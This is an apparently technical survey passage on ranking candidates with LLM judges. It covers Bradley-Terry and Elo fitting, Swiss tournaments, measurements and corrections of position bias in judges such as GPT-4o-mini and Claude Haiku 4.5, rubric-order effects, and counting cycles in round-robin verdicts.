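Under the fitted model, each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. R's fitted chances of beating S, W, U and T are 0.48, 0.92, 0.89 and 0.71, which add up to its three wins. S's fitted chances of beating R, P, Q and V are 0.52, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.84, which add up to its two wins.

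After a full round-robin with one verdict per pair, Bradley-Terry and the win count give the same order, because the fit makes each candidate's expected wins equal its actual wins. Suppose candidate i has a higher strength than candidate k. Then i has a better chance than k of beating any third candidate, and a better than even chance of beating k, so i has more expected wins and therefore more actual wins. By the same argument, candidates with equal wins must have equal strengths. A team that needs only the order can therefore skip the fit.

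After Swiss rounds, the argument fails because the two sums run over different opponents. R's opponents have an average strength of −0.66, while S's average 0.66. On average, a candidate of middling strength would win about three matches against the first group and only about two against the second. S therefore ends up with a slightly higher strength than R, despite winning two matches to R's three.

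S's direct win over R has no special weight in the fit. The chance pᵢⱼ equals e^θᵢ/(e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ), so in the product over all matches, each candidate's e^θ appears in the numerator once per win, whoever the opponent was. The denominator depends only on who played whom. The fit therefore uses only the schedule and the win counts. For a given schedule and win total, beating a strong candidate and losing to a weak one counts the same as the reverse.

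### When the fit does not exist

If the tournament had stopped after round 3, P would have won all three of its matches. Its expected wins would equal three only if its chance of winning each match were exactly 1, which no finite strength gives. Raising P's strength always makes the verdicts a little more probable, so the best value is infinite. W would have lost all three of its matches, so the best value for its strength would be minus infinity.

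In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford showed that, in general, a unique finite fit exists only if, however the candidates are divided into two groups, at least one candidate in each group has beaten a candidate in the other. A single unbeaten candidate breaks this condition. So does a group whose members have each lost to another member but never to a candidate outside the group.

After a short Swiss tournament, a plain Bradley-Terry fit nearly always lacks a finite solution. The earlier three-round example with eight candidates had to leave one unbeaten and one without a win, so it has no finite fit. Five rounds among two hundred candidates, as in Si and colleagues' ranking of research ideas, would leave about six unbeaten. Extra rounds don't necessarily help, because a clearly superior candidate may win every match. If the judge is perfectly consistent, even a round-robin gives no finite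 Bradley-Terry solution, although the win counts give the complete order.

Software doesn't always report the failure. An iterative fitting routine may stop after a set number of steps and return large numbers that depend mainly on when it stopped.

The usual solution is regularisation, which pulls the strengths towards zero. A simple version gives every candidate half a win and half a loss against an imaginary opponent of strength zero. Every candidate has then both beaten and lost to the same opponent, so Ford's condition holds. A candidate that won all three of its matches against average opponents now has 3.5 wins and half a loss, a ratio of 7 to 1, so its strength is ln 7, or about 1.9. If the designer adds a tenth of a win and a tenth of a loss instead, its strength is ln 31, or about 3.4. How far ahead an unbeaten candidate appears therefore depends largely on the amount the designer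 chooses to add.

Regularisation can also change the order. Adding half a win and half a loss to all eight candidates in the four-round example puts R back above S, with strengths of about 0.6 and 0.4. Very strong regularisation gives the same order as counting wins if everyone has played the same number of matches. For a short tournament, it is worth checking whether a reasonable change in the strength of regularisation alters the order.

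### Graded verdicts

So far a narrow win has counted as much as a crushing one. Some systems ask the judge for more than a winner. In *V1*, the judge compares two answers and gives each a rating from 1 to 10, and the higher rating wins. If the ratings are rᵢ and rⱼ, the match has the weight

wᵢⱼ = max(|rᵢ − rⱼ|/9, τ),

with τ set to 0.1. The answer's score, its weighted share of wins, is

μᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼvᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ,

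where vᵢⱼ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. (The main text of the paper lists these values the wrong way round, but the pseudocode has them right.)

Suppose an answer wins one match 9–3 and loses another 6–7. The weights are 6/9 and 1/9, so its score is 6/7, or about 0.86, compared with a plain win rate of 0.5. Ratings are whole numbers, and a gap of one point gives a weight of 0.11, so the minimum weight of 0.1 applies only to ties.

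The formula gives more weight to large gaps because they are meant to show that the judge is confident, but a large gap can also mean that the opponent was weak, and the formula doesn't correct for that. An easy 9–2 win over the worst answer counts seven times as much as an 8–7 win over the best one. The weighting also works against the schedule, because later matches pair answers with similar scores, and these matches tend to have small gaps and so count least. On one coding benchmark, Singh and colleagues' way of choosing pairs reached 76.3 percent accuracy, compared with 72.5 percent for random pairing, but that comparison doesn't show whether the weights help.

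Xu and colleagues used the judge's probabilities to score each comparison. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a judge that answers "A" may have put 70 percent on A and 30 percent on B. With soft labels, A gets 0.7 of a win and B gets 0.3. The researchers averaged these figures over both orders of the answers and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the totals. They compared soft labels with hard labels, which count anything above 0.5 as a full win, and rounded labels, which count anything from 0.475 to 0.525 as a draw.

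The test ranked 20 models in a round-robin judged by GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, and compared the results with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. Spearman's rank correlation was 85.4 percent with soft labels, 84.8 percent with rounded labels and 84.4 percent with hard labels. Kendall's correlation, which is easier to interpret, was 68.4, 67.4 and 66.3 percent, respectively. This means that 30, 31 and 32 of the 190 possible pairs of models were in the opposite order from the human ranking. Soft labels beat hard labels by only two pairs, which is too few to show that they are generally better.

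Soft labels have a practical advantage in short tournaments. If no probability is exactly 0 or 1, both sides get part of a win from every match, so no candidate is strictly unbeaten. The Bradley-Terry fit then exists as long as a chain of matches links all the candidates. However, soft labels require access to the judge's probabilities, which must reflect real uncertainty. If the judge reasons at length before answering, it may already have settled on a winner, and the probability will then be near 1 even when the match is close.

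### How the scoring systems compare on real votes

Daynauth and colleagues compared Elo and Bradley-Terry with Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is, so that a rating based on a few matches is treated as less certain than one based on thousands. The Markov chain method ranks models by how many imaginary walkers would gather at each one if they kept moving between models, usually towards the winner of a match.

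People gave all the verdicts, which came from two collections. The Chatbot Arena collection had 244,978 matches among 57 models, some with fewer than a thousand matches and others with over 30,000. The SLAM collection had eleven models, with between 501 and 529 matches each.

The researchers first found sets of three models in which the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third, and counted how often the final ranking kept that order. They then fitted each system to three quarters of the matches, predicted how many of the remaining matches each model would win, and scored the predictions using F1, where 1 is perfect.

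| System | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the balanced collection, the choice hardly mattered. The F1 scores were almost equal, and the percentages for keeping the order are consistent with about 120 sets of three, which would mean the best and worst systems differ by only six sets. The Bradley-Terry order had a rank correlation of 0.98 with a plain win rate. This fits the argument about round-robins that counting wins is nearly enough when all competitors have similar schedules.

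The systems differed on the uneven Arena data, and none was best on both tests. Bradley-Terry kept the most sets in order but predicted win totals less accurately than Elo, partly because it overestimated models that won most of their matches. Daynauth and colleagues still advise against Elo because it is unstable. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small or balanced collections and Glicko for large, uneven ones.

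These results don't transfer directly to a short tournament with a model as judge. Even the least active Arena model had 954 matches, whereas a candidate in a Swiss tournament may have five. With so few matches, ties and unbeaten candidates are more likely to cause problems than small differences between rating formulas.

### Elo in tournaments of research ideas

Despite its problems, Elo is popular for ranking research ideas. *Chain of Ideas* (2024) uses it in *Idea Arena*, which compares five automated methods for generating ideas, along with the ideas in real papers. For each of 50 topics, GPT-4o judged pairs of ideas in a round-robin on five criteria, such as novelty and feasibility. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. *Idea Arena* then calculates each method's Elo rating from its wins, losses and ties.

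The *Chain of Ideas* method finished 108 Elo points ahead of the next automated method with GPT-4o as judge, and 56 points ahead with human judges. By the Elo formula, those leads correspond to winning about 65 and 58 percent of matches against the next method. GPT-4o and the human judges picked the same winner 70.8 percent of the time. Because the tournament was a round-robin, a plain win rate would have given much the same order, so Elo mainly supplied a familiar scale. *Chain of Ideas* uses the win rate to choose among the few ideas it generates for a single topic.

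Draws are one reason to prefer Elo to a simple win percentage. *AInstein* (2025) reports a small tournament of proposed solutions to research problems, with the researchers as judges. Two systems each won five matches, a win rate of 25 percent, but one lost eight and the other twelve. That rate implies twenty matches each, so the first presumably drew seven and the second three. Their Elo ratings were 939 and 927. Counting each draw as half a win would also have separated them.

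Google's Co-Scientist has a better reason to use Elo, because its pool of candidates keeps changing. One of its agents runs what Google DeepMind (2026) calls an "idea tournament", partly through simulated scientific debates. This agent also summarises why hypotheses win or lose and passes the summary to the agents that write and revise them, so new hypotheses arrive during the tournament. Elo can give each one a default rating and adjust it after each match, without refitting the ratings to all past matches.

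The drawback is that a newcomer stays near the default rating until it has played several matches, however good it is. An older hypothesis may also be rated highly because it beat weaker early versions. Refitting a Bradley-Terry model from time to time would reduce both problems and would take almost no compute compared with the judge calls.

*CytoCoScientist* uses Elo more narrowly, to select the four hypotheses to test in each round. Wins, losses and ties update the ratings. These ratings set priority only within a round, so they cannot be compared across rounds.

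### What sorting discards

In the Bradley-Terry column of the example, P is 0.11 ahead of Q and R is about 0.9 ahead of T, but the sorted order puts each pair one place apart.

Some places in the final order rest on almost no evidence. S's lead over R is 0.06, which gives it a 51.6 percent chance of winning a rematch. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the curvature of the likelihood, is about 1.6, or 25 times the gap. This figure is rough because there were so few matches, but it is large enough that the sixteen verdicts don't establish which of the two is better, even though sorting by score puts S above R. When scores are exactly equal, as with U and V under Buchholz, many sorting routines keep the order in which the candidates were listed, so their places may depend on which output the model wrote first.

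Reporting tiers avoids some of this. *Ideation Arena* (2026), in which human experts compare research ideas from different systems, gives confidence intervals for its Elo ratings. The intervals of the top three systems overlap slightly, but all three are clearly separate from the middle of the table, so the researchers describe tiers. One research agent scored 177 points above the model it was built on, and their intervals did not overlap. For someone choosing four hypotheses to test, the cutoff is arbitrary if the fourth and fifth are in the same tier.

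## Position bias: when the order of presentation decides the winner

Position bias is the judge's tendency to prefer whichever candidate comes first, or second, in the prompt. It can decide a match between two candidates of similar quality, and it can change the final ranking if the same candidates keep getting the favoured position. Win counts, Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry strengths all carry this bias because they are calculated as if each verdict depended only on the two candidates.

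### Measuring position bias

The simplest measure is the first-position rate, the share of verdicts that go to the candidate shown first. If every pair appears in both orders, an unbiased judge picks the first candidate 50 percent of the time.

The swap-flip rate is the share of pairs in which swapping the order of the candidates changes the winner. Measuring it also takes two calls per pair, one with A first and one with B first. The winner has changed if the judge picks the first position both times or the second position both times.

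Let F be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first position in both orders, and S the share in which it picks the second position in both. If the judge can't declare a tie,

swap-flip rate = F + S,

first-position rate = 1/2 + (F − S)/2.

The flip rate is the sum of F and S, while the first-position rate depends on the difference between them, so a judge can have a first-position rate of 50 percent and still flip on many pairs. A judge that ignored the text and tossed a fair coin would have F and S at 25 percent each, which gives a flip rate of 50 percent with no position bias. The flip rate therefore mixes bias with randomness, and the difference between F and S measures the net lean towards one position.

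A high flip rate also limits accuracy, and calculating the limit doesn't require human labels. When one candidate is better and the judge flips, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. A judge with a flip rate of 50 percent can therefore average at most 75 percent accuracy over the two orders, even if all its stable verdicts are correct.

### What recent judges do

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured both kinds of flip. Four models each summarised the same 200 Guardian science articles, which gave six pairs of summaries per article, or 1,200 pairs. All summaries were kept to about a tenth of the article's length. Four judges compared each pair in both orders and had to name a winner. The researchers ran the whole test twice, once with the article before the two summaries in the prompt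 and once with it after them.

The last column of the table follows from F and S by the formula above.

| Judge | Place of the article | First both times (F) | Second both times (S) | Swap-flip rate | First-position rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 46.7% |
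| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 34.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | after | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 49.5% |

GPT-OSS-120B with the article last would pass a test based only on the first-position rate, but it flipped on almost a quarter of the pairs. Some of those flips may be random, because two of the four judges reason before answering and can change their verdicts between identical calls.

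Moving the article changed the direction of the bias in three of the four judges. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from strongly favouring the first summary to favouring the second. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which is the first when the article comes before the summaries and the second when it comes after. Position bias therefore depends on both the judge and the prompt, so a team that rearranges its prompt has to measure the bias again.

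Pairs of summaries that flipped were hardly more similar than pairs that didn't. Zarei and colleagues measured an average text similarity of 0.876 for pairs that flipped and 0.868 for the rest, on a scale where 1 means identical. They suggest that the judge relies on position when it can't distinguish the summaries by quality. That is plausible, since two texts can say similar things and still differ in quality, but for the same reason a simple similarity check won't identify which matches to distrust.

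The most extreme recent case is Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three judges compare summaries from an older collection, SummEval, in both orders at temperature 0. Haiku's verdict depended on the order in 908 pairs. It chose the second position both times in 794 of them, chose the first position both times in one, and showed a mixed pattern in the other 113. The collection appears to contain 1,000 comparisons, which would mean that Haiku's verdict depended on the order in about nine pairs in ten.

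GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, did much better, with 329 order-dependent pairs. It chose the second position both times in 273 of them and the first both times in 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent pairs, choosing the second position both times in 68 and the first in 38. So a newer judge is not necessarily less biased. The prompt asked for a single letter and no reasoning, which may have increased the bias, and Haiku might behave differently if it could compare the summaries in writing first.

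These results also weaken the idea that judges favour whichever summary is closer to the article. The article came before the summaries in this prompt too, yet all three judges leaned towards the second summary, which was further away.

Guan and Du report first-position rates for their knockout tournaments, in which several judges, each assessing one aspect such as logical soundness, compare two solutions. Across five problem sets and three models that wrote the solutions, 13 of the 15 rates were between 0.32 and 0.49, which the researchers interpret as a mild preference for the second solution. However, the judges could also answer that they had no preference. If those answers count in the total, an unbiased judge that abstains 30 percent of the time would have a first-position rate of 0.35, so the low rates may not reflect bias at all.

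Abstentions can't explain the two rates above one half, 0.54 and 0.68. The 0.68 rate comes from GPT-5-mini judging solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. On the same problems, the rate was 0.35 when GPT-5-mini judged solutions by GPT-5.2. So the lean toward one position can depend on the candidates as well as on the judge and the prompt.

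### How the bias reaches the ranking

Suppose eight equally good candidates play a round-robin, and the program always puts the candidate listed earlier first in the prompt. Suppose also that the judge picks the first position 60 percent of the time. The first candidate in the list appears first in all seven of its matches, so its expected score is 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 wins. The last candidate always appears second, so its expected score is 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 wins. Each step down the list lowers the expected score by 0.2 wins.

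This bias is modest compared with that of the judges above, but the first candidate still finishes above the last in 68 percent of such tournaments and below it in 17 percent, with the rest tied. With an unbiased judge, the first two figures would be about 40 percent each. Candidates are often listed in the order a model wrote them, so the ranking would partly reflect that order.

Position bias doesn't average out over more matches played in the same order. It can also produce cycles if the weaker candidate has the favoured position in certain matches.

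In a Swiss tournament, position bias can compound from round to round. Suppose a program sorts the eight candidates by score before each round, keeps tied candidates in their existing order, pairs neighbours, and puts the higher of the two first in the prompt. A simple implementation would do this without anyone intending it. The candidate at the top of the list appears first in round 1, and if it wins, it stays at the top and appears first again.

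With the same judge, this candidate wins all three rounds with probability 0.6³, or 21.6 percent. The candidate at the bottom of the initial list is shown second in round 1 and, as long as it keeps winning, in each later round, because it is always the lowest in its score group. Its chance of three wins is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. Since all eight candidates are equally good, each should have a 12.5 percent chance.

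Shuffling tied candidates before each round, as *SABER-MATH* does, removes the advantage of a candidate's place in the initial list. But if the leader still goes first in matches between candidates with different scores, and the judge prefers the first position, a lucky win raises the chance of another. If the judge prefers the second position, the same rule puts the leader at a disadvantage and pulls the scores together, which produces more ties and makes real differences harder to see.

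### Putting the candidates in random order

The easiest remedy is to choose at random, before each match, which output appears first. An output's place in a list or in the standings then gives it no expected advantage. This requires no extra calls, so there is little reason for any tournament to omit it.

Randomizing the order turns position bias into noise, but each individual verdict is still as biased as before. Suppose that without bias, the judge would pick the better candidate with log-odds of 1, or 73 percent of the time, and that position adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever candidate comes first. The better candidate then wins 88 percent of the time when it comes first (log-odds of 2) and 50 percent of the time when it comes second (log-odds of 0). With random order, it wins 69 percent of the time on average, compared with 73 percent without bias.

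After a drop from 73 to 69 percent, a team that counts wins to decide which of the two is better would need about 60 percent more matches to be equally sure of the result.

Chance also gives some candidates the favoured first position more often than others. In five Swiss rounds with two hundred candidates, about six would stand first in every match and another six would always stand second. A program can avoid this by giving the first position to whichever candidate has had it less often, as chess organisers do with the white pieces. In the round-robin of eight, each candidate can stand first in three or four of its seven matches. The largest difference in expected wins between equally good candidates then falls from 1.4 to 0.2.

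### Asking in both orders

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, so 500 matches require 1,000 calls. Many systems that do this accept a winner only if the judge picks the same candidate both times. The benefit of the second call depends on how the system handles pairs where the two verdicts disagree.

The table continues the example above, assuming that the errors in the two calls are independent.

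| Method | Calls | Better candidate wins | Tie | Worse candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased judge, one call | 1 | 73% | – | 27% |
| Biased judge, random order | 1 | 69% | – | 31% |
| Biased judge, both orders, disagreement is a tie | 2 | 44% | 50% | 6% |
| Biased judge, both orders, disagreement settled by a coin flip | 2 | 69% | – | 31% |

Judging a pair in both orders and settling disagreements with a coin flip gives exactly the same accuracy as one call in random order. Let x be the chance that the better candidate wins when it stands first, and y the chance when it stands second. A single call in random order is right with probability (x + y)/2. Two calls with a coin flip are right whenever both verdicts are right, plus half the time when only one is, which also comes to (x + y)/2, whether or not the errors are independent. The second call therefore adds nothing unless the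 system records the disagreement.

Counting the disagreement as half a point for each side keeps that record. The candidates' expected scores are the same as with the coin flip, but they vary less, and a full win is stronger evidence because the better candidate wins 88 percent of the decided matches. The drawback is that many matches end in ties. If position shifts the log-odds by 3 instead of 1, 87 percent of these matches are tied, and most candidates have similar scores after a five-round tournament.

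Guan and Du flip a coin when one of their aspect judges contradicts itself. A knockout match must produce a winner, but individual judges can still call a tie. Five judges vote on each match, and those with no preference already count for neither side. Treating a contradictory judge the same way would let the consistent judges decide, whereas a random vote can override their decision.

### Letting the judge call a tie

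Another approach is to let the judge call two candidates equal, so that it doesn't have to choose by position. When Zarei and colleagues tested this option alone, it made judges less consistent in six of eight settings. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the judge changed its preferred candidate when the order was reversed, or if it declared a tie in only one order. With the article first, the option reduced the share of pairs on which GPT-5-mini changed its preference from 27.1 to 12.8 percent, but the model declared a tie in only one order on another 26.4 percent.

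DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option in only one of its 1,200 pairs with the article first, but its inconsistency still rose from 53.2 to 69.8 percent. Merely adding the option to the prompt changed how it chose between the two summaries.

The "equal" option worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of each summary on four criteria and then compared the summaries on each criterion separately. Adding both the analysis and the option to judging by criterion cut inconsistency by 44 to 65 percent in all eight settings. But much of the improvement came from ties. The judges called a tie in both orders in 51 to 67 percent of comparisons on a single criterion, and named the same winner in both orders in only 9 to 29 percent.

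For a tournament, this replaces many unreliable wins with reliable ties. That is an improvement if picking a false winner would do serious harm, but a ranking needs some decided matches, and four criteria may still leave a pair undecided. The study had no human verdicts for comparison, so it can't show whether the judge was right to call so many summaries equal.

Telling the judge to ignore the order is unlikely to help. A related test, described below, measured the bias caused by the order of grades in a scoring guide, and such an instruction left that bias at 99 percent of its original strength.

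### Adding an order term to the Bradley-Terry model

Instead of trying to remove the bias from the verdicts, a team can estimate it and correct the ranking. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each judge its own order term. If candidate i has strength sᵢ, the log-odds that the judge picks i over j are

sᵢ − sⱼ + b when i stands first,

sᵢ − sⱼ − b when i stands second.

A positive b means the judge favours the first position. Cai and colleagues take the idea from Davidson and Beaver, who in 1977 extended the Bradley-Terry model to cover order effects within a pair. The judge in the round-robin example, which picks the first of two equal candidates 60 percent of the time, has a b of 0.41, equivalent to about 70 Elo points.

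*BayesJudge* uses the same kind of term, but its values are half as large and its model also allows for ties. Converted to the scale used here, its estimates are −0.22 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.14 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Leaving ties aside, these judges would pick the first of two equal summaries about 45, 24 and 1 percent of the time, respectively.

If the judge sees a pair in both orders, the average of the two log-odds is the difference in strength, and half the gap between them is the position bias b. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their model, one order is not enough to tell whether a candidate won because it was better or because it was shown first. Their model treats each pair as a separate problem, whereas a tournament provides more information because the same candidates appear in several matches.

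Suppose A, B and C have each played the other two once, always in list order. If the order effect b were zero, the log-odds of A over C would equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. With a real order effect, that sum includes b twice, while the log-odds of A over C include it only once, so the sum is larger by b. The general rule given by Cai and colleagues implies that any three candidates that have all played each other are enough to separate b from the strengths. A team that compares one new output with five old ones, always putting the new one first, has no such group of three, so it can't separate b from the strengths however many times it repeats the matches.

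A short tournament may not separate the two well, even though they can be separated in principle. A match gives the most information about b when the verdict is a toss-up, and even if every match is a toss-up, the standard error of b after m matches is at least 2/√m. For the 28 matches of an eight-candidate round-robin, this minimum is 0.38, almost as large as the b of 0.41 that the tournament would need to detect. For 500 matches it is 0.09. A team that uses the same judge and prompt repeatedly could estimate b from all its past tournaments.

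Adding a term for presentation order to the statistical model credits a candidate for often appearing in the position the judge favors less. Like the credit for facing strong opponents, this credit depends on the candidate's schedule, not on which of those matches it won.

Cai and colleagues also warn against averaging the two orders before fitting a plain Bradley-Terry model, as the researchers who ranked 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo did. For three candidates spaced one unit of strength apart and a judge with b = 3, averaging gives log-odds of 0.20 between neighbours and 0.54 between the best and the worst. A Bradley-Terry model requires the log-odds between the best and the worst to equal the sum of the two steps, 0.41, so no set of strengths fits. The estimated distances between candidates are therefore wrong, but in a full round-robin with both orders, the expected win totals still rank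 the candidates correctly.

To test the order term on real verdicts, Cai and colleagues had 21 judges compare responses from three human preference datasets in both orders, producing over 410,000 judgments. For five order-sensitive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, they then kept a set of judgments with only 5 percent of comparisons in the swapped order. A fit that ignored both the order and the identity of the judge became much worse at predicting human verdicts, while the fits with an order term stayed stable. A version of *DIAL* without the order term also got worse when the researchers added eight artificial judges that decided purely by position.

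These tests ranked 5 to 20 models using a lot of data, which suits the method better than a single tournament of answers would. The method also assumes that b is the same in every match. GPT-5-mini's first-position rates of 0.35 and 0.68 on the same mathematics problems suggest that b can vary with the candidates, even allowing for abstentions. If it does, using one term per judge corrects some matches too much and others too little.

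### Interleaving long candidates

In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) changed the layout of the judge's prompt. They used a Swiss schedule to rank twelve language models as counsellors. Each model held sessions of 40 to 50 turns with 100 simulated clients, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, compared the transcripts. When the prompt contained one whole session followed by the other, the model in position A won 56.8 percent of the comparisons and the model in position B won 37.5 percent, even though the researchers played every match in both orders.

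They therefore cut the sessions into stages and alternated which model the judge reads first. The judge reads stage 1 from model A, stage 1 from model B, stage 2 from B, stage 2 from A, and so on. The split between positions A and B became 47.4 to 46.0 percent.

Chen and colleagues rightly conclude that swapping is not enough to eliminate the bias, but swapping could never have changed the 56.8 to 37.5 split, because it only ensures that both models benefit from the bias equally often. The ranking from swapped matches may have been fair on average while individual verdicts were noisy. Interleaving reduces the bias within each verdict, so fewer matches should end in contradictory verdicts. The researchers still play each interleaved match twice with the roles reversed, which makes sense because one model goes first more often when the number of stages is odd.

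The method suits candidates that divide into matching parts, such as conversations that follow the same script or research proposals with the same headings. Splitting up two programs or two proofs that take different routes would make both harder to follow. Even for conversations, splitting could make the judge less sensitive to the coherence of the whole session.

### The order of the grades in a rubric

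Position bias can also affect pointwise scoring, where the judge sees only one candidate. Many scoring prompts include a rubric that lists what each grade means, and the judge can favour a grade because of its place in that list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, using six open models as judges and grades from 1 to 5. Some judges favoured the first option in the list and others favoured the last. GPT-OSS-120B came closest to using every position equally.

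The researchers then ranked four candidates per prompt under two conditions. In both, the judge graded each candidate ten times, and the candidate's score was the average of those grades. In the "balanced" condition, the list of possible grades appeared in ten different orders, so that every grade stood in every position twice. In the "fixed" condition, the list always ran from 1 to 5. The top candidate differed between conditions on 21 to 38 percent of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, depending on the collection, and on 15 to 41 percent across all six judges.

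Some of these changes in the top candidate may come from breaking ties rather than correcting biased grades, so the figures don't measure how often bias chose the winner. At temperature 0, the ten fixed-order grades hardly vary, so the fixed-order scores are mostly whole numbers and two candidates can easily tie for first. Using ten different orders gives averages such as 3.9 and 4.1, which separate those candidates. This would help explain why the least biased judge changed its top choice about as often as the others.

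The balanced scores agreed better with human ratings than the fixed scores in 8 of 12 tests, mainly for strongly biased judges, and the fixed scores were never detectably better. Ten random orders worked about as well as ten balanced ones, and three balanced orders gave 70 percent of the gain from ten. A team that uses grades to seed a tournament could therefore remove most of this effect with three calls per candidate.

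The order in which a prompt lists its grading criteria can also affect the grades. When Xu and colleagues reordered criteria such as coherence and relevance in prompts that asked for several grades at once, the grades shifted detectably in 58 of 60 tests, in one case by 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Tournament judges that compare candidates on a list of criteria may be affected in the same way, and swapping the candidates would not reveal it.

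## Non-transitive results: when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the three candidates form a cycle, and no ranking agrees with all three verdicts. Position bias can cause cycles, but they also occur when the judge picks the same winner of each pair in both presentation orders. A short schedule may include only two of the three matches, which leaves the cycle undetected.

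### Counting cycles from the win counts

After a full round-robin without ties, the win counts alone give the number of cycles. For n candidates with win counts s₁ to sₙ,

number of cycles = C(n,3) − Σ C(sᵢ,2).

The number of ways to choose three candidates from n is C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, and the number of ways to choose two from s is C(s,2) = s(s − 1)/2. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the formula in 1940 as a check on human judges. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that rank people for housing and emergency care.

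The formula works because among any three candidates without a cycle, exactly one beats both others. A candidate with s wins has beaten C(s,2) pairs of opponents, so the sum counts each cycle-free triple once, and the remaining triples are cycles.

Suppose five candidates play a round-robin, and every verdict fits the order A, B, C, D, E except that E beats A. The win counts are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. A candidate with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 of the ten triples are transitive. The other three are cycles: A–B–E, A–C–E and A–D–E.

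A single surprising verdict produced all three cycles. If the surprise had been C beating B, there would have been no cycles, because the results would fit the order A, C, B, D, E. In general, reversing one verdict between candidates d places apart creates d − 1 cycles, so the number of cycles can differ from the number of mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) instead uses the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to make the results consistent, which is one in this example.

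If a judge picks each winner by a fair coin toss, a quarter of all triples are cyclic on average. The three matches in a triple have eight equally likely outcomes, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction. Eight candidates form 56 triples, so the average is 14 cycles.

This baseline applies only if the judge must name a winner. When ties are possible, results can also be inconsistent without a cycle, for example if A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. The three matches between A, B and C then have 27 possible outcomes, and 14 of them fit no ranking, even one that allows ties, so a judge that chose between win, loss and tie at random would be inconsistent on 52 percent of triples.

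### Measurements on GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo

The most detailed measurements come from Xu and colleagues, who also used their ranking of 20 models to compare soft and hard labels. Their judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, are now several generations old. They used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally compares every model with one fixed opponent, and picked four sets of three models with large or small differences in strength. Each judge compared every pair of answers four times, twice in each order, and its preference was the average of the four probabilities.

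Their main measure is the share of instructions on which the three preferences are inconsistent. An average between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie, and inconsistencies that involve ties count in full. (The paper's printed list of inconsistent patterns includes the perfectly consistent order B, A, C, which looks like a misprint.)

They also measured how far the preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. If a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.7 and B to C with probability 0.7, Bradley-Terry predicts that it will prefer A to C with probability 0.84. A judge that prefers A to C with probability 0.6 creates no cycle but still departs from the prediction. For each pair, the researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the observed preference with the one predicted from the other two pairs. The divergence is zero when the two match. They then averaged the three results.

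The table shows the share of inconsistent instructions, first with the tie band and then without it. Without the band, nearly all the inconsistencies are true cycles.

| Difference between A and B | Difference between B and C | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
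| large | small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| small | large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| small | small | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Most of the inconsistencies in GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates of 20.9 to 22.9 percent involve ties. The 25 percent rate for a coin-tossing judge counts only cycles, so the figures are not directly comparable. Without the tie band, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate never exceeds 2 percent.

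That doesn't make GPT-3.5-Turbo a good judge. Swapping the order of the answers changed its preference in at least one pair on more than 96 percent of the instructions, so its averages were mostly close to 0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a bias toward longer answers, determined whether the averages fell above or below 0.5. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, because answers can be ranked by length. The Bradley-Terry measure does distinguish the two judges, with values of about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo.

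GPT-4-Turbo was less consistent when the models it judged were more alike. Without the tie band, it was inconsistent on 2 of the 805 instructions when both differences were large and on 23 when both were small. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern.

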